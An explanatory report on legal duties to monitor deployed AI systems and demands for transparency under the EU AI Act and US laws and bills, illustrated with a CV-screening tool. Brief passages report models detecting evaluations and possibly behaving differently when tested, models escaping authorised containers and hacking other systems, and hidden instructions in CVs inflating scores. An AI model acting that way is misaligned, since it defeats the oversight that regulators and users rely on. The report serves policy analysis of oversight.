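# Mandatory monitoring of deployed AI systems and the limits of full transparency

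## What do "continuous monitoring" and "full transparency" mean?

In AI law and practice, monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves once people are using it, as distinct from testing it beforehand. Lawmakers are beginning to require it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require companies that sell high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their life. In the United States, some laws and bills place reporting duties on the companies that train the most capable models. Campaigners and legislators often also demand that companies be transparent about the models themselves, and some call for "full transparency".

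Both phrases are less precise than they sound. Continuous monitoring can mean an alarm that goes off within seconds or a review every few months. Politicians have asked for transparency when they wanted a list of copyrighted works, the records of a security incident or something like a nutrition label.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for definitions, found them inconsistent, and proposed their own. They define a model as an architecture and its trained parameters. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the AI Act (reproduced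 in *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) similarly says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission usually considers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, to be systems because they usually have some form of interface.

A software company might build a hiring tool on a general-purpose language model licensed from the laboratory that trained it. The company adds a page where recruiters upload CVs, instructions on what the model should look for, and code that turns the model's answer into a score. The model and these additions together make up the system. A bank then buys the tool and uses it to draw up shortlists. In European law, the software company is the system's provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the bank is the deployer because it uses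 the system in its own work. The laboratory is the provider of the underlying model. American laws generally use the term "developer" instead of "provider".

The AI Act lists CV screening as a high-risk use, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, points out that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a human makes it.

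A company's role can also change. According to the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), if the bank's recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a purchased hiring tool, the bank may take on the provider's much heavier duties because it has put a general-purpose tool to a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a company can also take on these duties by putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system or by substantially modifying such a system. Under the draft, the chatbot's maker cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses.

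Whether a fault lies in the model or in the system around it can determine who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the underlying model's developer, because components of the system had drawn out the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Those changes applied to the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model itself.

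The split also limits what each company can see. The laboratory knows its model but may not know that a bank is using it to rank job applicants, while the bank knows whom it hired but may not know that the laboratory has replaced the model.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Companies now routinely test models before releasing them. The case for also monitoring them after release rests on what those tests leave out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) makes this case. It was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, and is catalogued as NIST AI 800-4.

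One reason is that inputs change. A hiring tool that its provider tuned on CVs from past years may later receive CVs that list new job titles, come from applicants in another country, or were written by other AI systems. Engineers use the term "drift" for changes in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can degrade performance.

Most generative models can also give different outputs for the same input, so one good result on a CV doesn't show that the system will always handle that CV well. Testing can also miss rare failures. If a tool goes badly wrong on one application in a thousand, a test of 500 applications has about a 61% chance of finding no failures (0.999 to the power of 500). An employer that puts 200,000 applications through the same tool should expect around 200 such failures.

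People also find new uses. A manager who likes the hiring tool may start using it to choose whom to promote, a use the provider never tested. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which, as Rao and colleagues note, raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests than in ordinary use.

These are good reasons to think monitoring is necessary, but they don't show that anyone knows how to do it well. The NIST report is much less reassuring on that point.

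### Six things to monitor

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit behind the report, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. They drew about 200 outside experts from industry, universities and civil society, and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks and paper excerpts into six categories of monitoring.

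The categories are broad, and Rao and colleagues don't prescribe a fixed metric for any of them. The measurements below are examples of what each category could mean for the hiring tool.

| Category | Question | A possible measurement for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Each month, the share of a fixed set of expert-graded CVs on which the tool agrees with the experts |
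| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours of downtime, and seconds per CV on given hardware |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often recruiters overrule the ranking, and whether they choose better with the tool than without it |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | The share of trial CVs whose hidden instructions succeed in raising the score |
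| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws and other rules? | The share of applicants who received a required notice about the use of AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Differences in rejection rates between groups of applicants, across all employers that use the tool |

Some of these numbers are easy to get. Any competent engineering team can count hours of downtime. But the last row would need data from many employers who have no particular reason to share it, and "human flourishing" has no agreed unit.

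The report's central finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. For functionality, participants worried more about finding sound methods of measurement than about what to measure, while for compliance it was the reverse. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the published papers, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

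This evidence has limits. The team worked from notes, without recordings, and the two smaller workshops were by invitation. The literature search stopped in June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field, and commercial monitoring tools were already multiplying then. The report is best read as a careful account of what practitioners find hard. It shows that the people who do monitoring lack methods they trust, but it cannot show that monitoring fails, because the team did not measure how often monitoring catches a failure.

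### How continuous is "continuous"?

A participant in one of the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report does not answer the question. Its definition of monitoring includes any type of measurement, "potentially" a continuous one.

In law, "continuous" monitoring rarely means monitoring second by second. For example, Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* reports that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, requires "ongoing monitoring and periodic human review" of the AI they put to high-impact uses. Such a rule requires a process that continues for as long as the system is in use, with people looking at the results from time to time.

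The looseness has a practical reason, since some things take much longer to measure than others. Software can detect within seconds that the hiring tool has stopped responding. Checking whether its scores are still accurate requires someone to grade a fresh batch of CVs, which may take weeks. The bank learns only after a year whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job, and only about those it hired. A sensible schedule probably also depends on events, so that a new version of the underlying model triggers new checks even if none are due. Workshop participants also raised the choice between timed and event-driven checks, but did not settle it.

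### Transparency of what, and to whom?

"Full transparency" would mean that everything about a model is open or explained. It helps to break this into the things a company could disclose:

- **documentation**, such as the "system cards" in which companies describe a model's abilities, test results and known risks;
- **training data**, either the material itself or a description of it;
- **code and weights**, with which an outsider could run the model independently;
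- **logs**, the stored records of what went into a system, what came out and what actions it took;
- **reasons for outputs**, for instance why the hiring tool placed one applicant below another.

Who receives the information matters just as much. A company might publish it, file it with a regulator, show it to an auditor under a duty of confidence, or give it only to the person a decision affects. Letting an auditor inspect a model's weights in a secure room is very different from posting them on a public website, though a campaigner could call either transparency.

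Most demands involve one or two of these combinations. The mildest demand is for public documentation. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Britt, four American senators, two from each party, compared system cards to nutrition labels and urged companies to keep monitoring their models and to disclose new developments relevant to security and user safety. In September 2026 the same four proposed a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

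The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from March 2026, would require companies to publish some information and send some only to the FTC, including personal data and anything that would weaken a model's cybersecurity if published. Companies would provide a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data sources and a broad description of the data's size and composition. They could redact passages to protect security or public safety if they identified and justified each redaction. Fully open-source models, the closest case to full transparency, would be exempt. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) presents the disclosures as useful to consumers, citing models that influence decisions on loans, housing and law enforcement.

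The European Parliament has used the phrase "full transparency" about training data. Its resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. It suggests that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, could handle the information and notify the owners. If a company failed to comply, courts would presume that it had used the work in question unless it proved otherwise. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, and is not binding (Eunews, 2026). The demand is exacting, but its purpose is to get authors paid, and an itemised list of books would be of little help in judging whether a model is safe.

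Requests for logs tend to follow incidents. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including logs, about recent security lapses. Both companies gave partial answers and withheld the logs. Casar wrote to each company, "Your response was insufficient," according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic had not disclosed how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to confine it.

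Campaign groups have mostly asked for measures other than full transparency. On 16 September 2026 twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, complained in a letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that transparency "will continue to fall short" without such standards. The letter does not ask companies to publish weights, code or training data. A month later Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a limited form of disclosure, in which companies would tell only the government, and only about how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta,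 2026).

Reasons for outputs get the least attention in these statements, although they are what the rejected applicant would most want. A notice that the bank used AI does not give them. The other disclosures might not either, because people can have access to information without understanding it. Access can still matter. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. But if the bank's tool ran on a model whose weights anyone could download, and the bank logged every score, its engineers could inspect every number in the model and replay the applicant's case as often as they liked, and they might still be unable to tell her why she came forty-first.

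## What does EU law require after an AI system is released?

The main European rule on monitoring is Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. For example, if a software company sells a hiring tool to a bank, the company must monitor the tool even though the bank uses it. The bank has smaller duties, and separate rules cover the laboratory that trained the underlying model. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk rules, so for now companies are mostly preparing for these duties.

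### What Article 72 asks of the provider

The Act's definition of post-market monitoring, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page first requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and the risks. It doesn't define proportionality in numbers. A company whose tool sorts applications for one seasonal employer could reasonably do less than one whose tool ranks a million people a year.

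The monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the product's lifetime, which suggests that waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the product still meets the requirements that applied when it went on sale. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A hiring tool could therefore score CVs well but fail on human oversight because recruiters had stopped reading the CVs themselves.

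Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the bank passes the tool's shortlist to a second AI product that scores interviews, and each product lets through 50% of one group of applicants and 40% of another. If the two work independently, 25% of the first group and 16% of the second get through both. The second group's pass rate has dropped from 80% of the first group's to 64%, and neither provider would see the drop in its own figures. The article does not specify how a provider should get data about another company's product.

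All this must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation that a provider prepares to show authorities that its system complies. If a product, such as a medical device, already has a monitoring plan under EU safety law, its provider may add the AI elements to that plan as long as the protection is equivalent.

The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law enforcement bodies. A company that sells a system to the police may therefore know less about how it performs than a company that sells to banks. The Act partly makes up for this in one case, when police search recorded footage for a particular person's face. Police must document each use and send annual reports to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces product rules) and the data protection authority. These reports also exclude sensitive operational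 data.

### Where the data comes from

Much of the data would come from logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act lists minimum entries: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring tools, so the software company chooses which events to record, and that choice largely determines what anyone can later find out.

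Even good logs of this kind may miss the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people and AI systems divide and check work, which records of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. The hiring tool's log might show that a recruiter approved a shortlist at 4:52 pm, but not whether she had read any of the CVs.

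The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the bank's duties. The bank must use the tool as instructed, have competent people with real authority oversee it, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and, "where relevant", inform the provider. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. If there is a serious incident, the bank must give notice immediately, starting with the provider, and the reporting rules in Article 73 apply.

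The bank must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider must also keep the logs it controls, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a repost of the Act, shows. Six months is short for hiring, because a bank that deletes its logs then won't have them by the time it can judge the people it hired. The reference to the tool's purpose arguably requires a longer period, although privacy law favors a shorter one. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

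A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met its monitoring duty under Article 26. This applies to banks as deployers generally, so it seems to cover hiring tools as well as credit-scoring tools. But rules written to keep banks financially sound may barely address whether a CV score is fair.

The Act sets no format or schedule for the data that deployers send to providers, so a lot will depend on their contracts. A lot will also depend on the contract between the software company and the laboratory. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires them to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply. A sensible agreement would require the laboratory to give notice before it replaces the model.

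### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The laboratory has no duty under Article 72 unless it also sells a high-risk system. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

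The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on monitoring. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) compares the code's Measure 3.5 with Article 72. Both require companies to collect and analyse relevant data through a range of internal and external methods, but neither specifies how to analyse it. Once the authorities have assessed the code as adequate, a provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies.

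Under Article 72, the software company checks whether its tool still works properly for the bank's applicants, while under Measure 3.5 the laboratory checks for dangers on a much larger scale, such as people using its model to carry out cyberattacks. The laboratory's monitoring would probably miss a thousand unfairly ranked applicants, so it is a poor substitute for the software company's.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market were given two more years. The 2026 amendments did not delay these rules. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

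### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amendments came in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that changes the AI Act and two other laws. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
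|---|---|---|
| Template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, voluntary, as part of guidance |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Rules for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to technical standards, guidance and national authorities not being in place on time. In summer 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only a handful of countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their single points of contact, and that several had not yet appointed any authorities.

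The Omnibus changed only the third paragraph of Article 72, which covers the monitoring plan. The original wording, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of elements that every plan had to include. The Omnibus removed that power, a change the Commission presents as giving businesses more flexibility. Providers still have to write a plan, but they may now have the template only three months before the rules for hiring tools begin, rather than six months as under the original timetable. A provider that wants to be ready will have to design most of its monitoring without the template.

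### Does Article 72 already apply?

Formally, the monitoring requirement in Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026. Article 113, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, makes the Act apply from that date except for the parts it lists. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* reads the text the same way.

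For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus moved the formal start of the monitoring duty to an earlier date. The original exception, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, postponed the classification rule for these products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The new wording postpones only the three sections, so the monitoring duty for AI in a medical device now formally starts two years before the requirements whose compliance it is supposed to check. Lawmakers may not have intended this, but the Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, already limited the delay to those sections.

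In practice, Article 72 has nothing to act on yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check are in Section 2. Neither section applies yet. Article 111 removes any remaining doubt for systems now on the market. It says that the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the postponed rules begin only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Every hiring tool on sale today falls into that group. (The Act's outright bans apply regardless, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.)

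So the software company is very unlikely to breach Article 72 before 2 December 2027, whatever it does. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* also give 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the start dates for the high-risk obligations, and don't mention an earlier start for monitoring.

The exemption can last well beyond those dates. According to the Omnibus's preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A company that makes its first sale in November 2027 could go on selling the same design for years with no duty to monitor it. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the underlying language model seems likely to count, and AI companies do that often, so many exemptions may be short. But the rule also gives companies a reason to describe updates as minor or to delay useful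 ones. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modifications, according to a document on IPEX, a platform for exchange between the EU's parliaments.

### A monitoring plan for a hiring tool

Suppose the software company launches a new CV-screening tool in January 2028, when the rules apply in full, and sells it to the bank. Before release, the tool agreed with expert graders in 90% of cases on whether to shortlist an applicant. The Act sets no thresholds or intervals, so the figures below are illustrative.

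| What to measure | Who holds the data | How often | What triggers correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on 300 recent CVs | The bank, which sends the company the results | Every three months | Agreement below 85% |
| Shortlisting rates by sex, age and ethnic origin | The bank, which sends only totals | Every three months | A gap that chance is unlikely to explain |
| How often recruiters change the ranking | The bank, in its logs | Every month | Almost never, or twice as often as usual |
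| Whether hidden instructions in trial CVs raise the score | The company | Every month and before each new version | Any success |
| Change in score when a chatbot rewrites the same CV | The company | Every six months | An average gain of more than five places in 100 |
| Changes to the underlying model | The laboratory, which must notify the company by contract | At each change | Any change: repeat the checks before switching |

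Small choices in such a plan, such as the sample size, can determine whether it works. If the tool's true agreement rate is still 90%, the rate in a sample of 300 CVs will fall below 85% by chance well under 1% of the time. In a sample of 50, this would happen about 12% of the time, and the company would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Either sample size would comply with the wording of Article 72.

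The row on group differences is the hardest to fill. Ethnic origin belongs to the special categories of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. A new Article 4a in the Omnibus allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass it to anyone else. The bank would therefore have to calculate the rates itself and send the totals to the company. Article 4a does not require this, so the bank could decline, and the company might never learn how its tool treats different ethnic groups.

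Suppose the agreement rate drops to 82% in April, shortly after the laboratory replaced its model. The company should find the cause and correct it, perhaps by going back to the old model while it adjusts its instructions. The bank could probably keep using the tool in the meantime, with recruiters reading more of the CVs. If the April figures instead suggest that the tool rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group far more often than those from other groups, the bank has reason to suspect a risk to a fundamental right. It must then inform the company and the authority and suspend the tool, even if the company disputes the figures.

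### Who checks the provider?

The obvious objection is that the provider chooses what to measure and what result counts as bad, writes the instructions that guide the bank's monitoring, and then analyses the results, with a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, no outside body has to assess the system before it goes on sale. Among the listed uses, the Omnibus's preamble mentions outside assessors only for biometric systems. A company could measure only downtime and customer satisfaction, call that proportionate, and hear nothing from a regulator for years.

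The case for leaving the duty loose is that high-risk systems have little in common. A template detailed enough to be useful for a hiring tool would be a poor fit for border control or a medical device. The European Parliament and Council argue similarly in the preamble that dropping the binding template lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. Monitoring methods are also immature, as the NIST report described, so a binding method adopted in 2026 might have committed thousands of companies to a poor one.

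This is a good reason to leave the method open, but a weaker reason to let the provider assess its own system. Article 72 does not require companies to file their thresholds with the regulator in advance or their results every year, though lawmakers could have required both and still let each company choose its measurements.

The Act lets some outside bodies check a provider's monitoring. The market surveillance authority can ask for the monitoring plan because it is part of the technical documentation. Under the amended Article 77, a national equality body can also request the plan through that authority if its work requires it. If the laboratory sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise the tool instead, and could order the company to give access to the system and explain it, or appoint independent experts to help. These powers could make self-monitoring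 much more honest, since a provider that expects someone to read its plan has a reason to write a serious one. But nearly all of them depend on a regulator deciding to investigate, and in the summer of 2026 several countries had not yet appointed one.

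## What would American laws and bills require?

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 72. Three states have passed laws about the most capable AI models, and a White House memo requires federal agencies to monitor some of the AI they use. Several proposals in Congress would go much further, but none has become law.

Most of these laws and bills are about catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that an AI system carries out by itself. In the hiring example, they concern the laboratory much more than the software company or the bank. Unfairly ranking a million applicants would fall well outside their definitions of catastrophic harm.

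### The laws already passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on companies that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

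New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that companies should implement and publish safety frameworks.

These laws mainly make companies produce documents. SB 53 doesn't require a company to take any particular measurement of a model in use, or to measure anything at set intervals. It can still lead to monitoring indirectly, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If a company commits in its framework to a weekly review of how people use the model, it must do so. But companies write their own frameworks, and they can keep their commitments vague so that they are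 easier to meet.

The rule closest to continuous monitoring applies to the federal government's own use of AI. Memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, and their ongoing monitoring should detect changes to the system, its data and the setting in which people use it. An agency that can't meet the memo's minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

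A federal agency that screened job applicants with the software company's tool would probably have to monitor it under memo M-25-21. The memo would not bind the bank, and it would affect the software company only through its contract with the agency. A memo is also much easier to replace than a law, and M-25-21 replaced one that was barely a year old.

### The proposals in Congress

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that about seven weeks later they introduced its core, the part on frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is still in talks with her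 but has not formally joined the revised bill.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, the next day. An earlier Senate draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

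The July version of FRONTIER is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. The details below may change a good deal, but they show what lawmakers think oversight should look like.

### Who would be covered?

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in every tier have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The money thresholds apply to totals over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

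| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A public safety framework; a yearly audit of compliance with it; registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

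A company's revenue is an awkward measure of the danger its AI poses. The Great American AI Act draft would have covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* notes that this would exempt a company with enormous resources but nothing to sell, such as the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

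FRONTIER partly closes this gap, since its lowest tier has no revenue requirement. But the large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not need a safety framework or an audit. It would have to report incidents, but would have to publish a report on a model only if it released that model. That seems like a gap, because a company could do a lot of harm with a powerful model that it used only to build the next one.

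### Who would do the watching?

There are broadly three approaches to oversight. In the first, the company monitors itself, as it does under the state laws and mostly does under Article 72. This is cheap and quick to start because the company already has the logs and the engineers, but the company also has an interest in finding nothing wrong. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs objects that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems.

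Another approach, used in the Great American AI Act draft, FRONTIER and MONITOR, is to have outside bodies called independent verification organisations assess companies on an ongoing basis. Under FRONTIER, the government licenses these organisations and developers hire them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can.

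*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on the Obernolte-Trahan proposal, describes verification as a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. The FRONTIER text only partly fits that description, because it defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and handling of detected risks. A verifier could run its own tests on the model, but the definition doesn't require any.

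The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint that relied on private assessors, makes a good case for government assessment. There are only about five frontier laboratories, and building a new industry to assess them could well take longer than having the government do it. Government assessment might also be more independent.

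According to the same commentary, such a requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that held the monitoring workshops. CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. With five companies to watch, the number of evaluators needed is probably manageable, but hiring them may be harder because the laboratories would pay them several times as much.

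These approaches can overlap. In September, Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors within AI companies. His bill relies on outside organisations, but that idea would still allow an outside organisation to keep staff at a laboratory.

### What could a verifier see?

FRONTIER has the most detailed requirements. A very large developer must give its verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. This could include logs of how customers use a model, though they aren't named in the text. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but these must be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier must describe in its report any material limits the developer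 places on its access.

The public would see much less. The developer must publish a summary of each report and a redacted copy within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details, its own methods of preventing risks, and several other kinds of information, but it must give a reason. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, can ask for a review of redactions that seem too broad. The bill also exempts the reports sent to the government from freedom of information requests. This is far from full transparency, but it gives the most access to the people whose job is to use the information.

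The verifier has to judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an "acceptable" level. FRONTIER defines this as enough mitigation to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and the bill leaves most of the method to them. To get a licence, each must submit a plan of its benchmarks and techniques that the government finds adequate.

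### What would happen after release?

Suppose the laboratory is a very large developer and releases a new model in March. In June its verifier reports that the catastrophic risk is acceptable. In August, customers find that the model can break into corporate networks far more reliably than the laboratory's tests had suggested.

Once the verifier decides that its June finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the laboratory and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the bill would create. The laboratory then has seven days to say how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The laboratory must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. The supplemental report must also assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic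 risk. If the verifier concludes that the model poses such a risk, it must also refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The verifier has to report at least every six months, even if nothing goes wrong. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. The duties cover models the company uses internally as well as those it has released.

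This oversight of deployed models is much more than the state laws require, but the bill doesn't require anyone to measure the models continuously. It also doesn't specify which data the verifier should collect, how often to check them or what change should trigger an alert. If the verifier samples customers' conversations only before each report, it may not learn about the August problem until December, or may first read about it in a newspaper.

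### What could the government order?

Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day per violation, and willful violations would be a crime.

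MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE draft would require models to meet government safety standards and allow the Secretary of Commerce to block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

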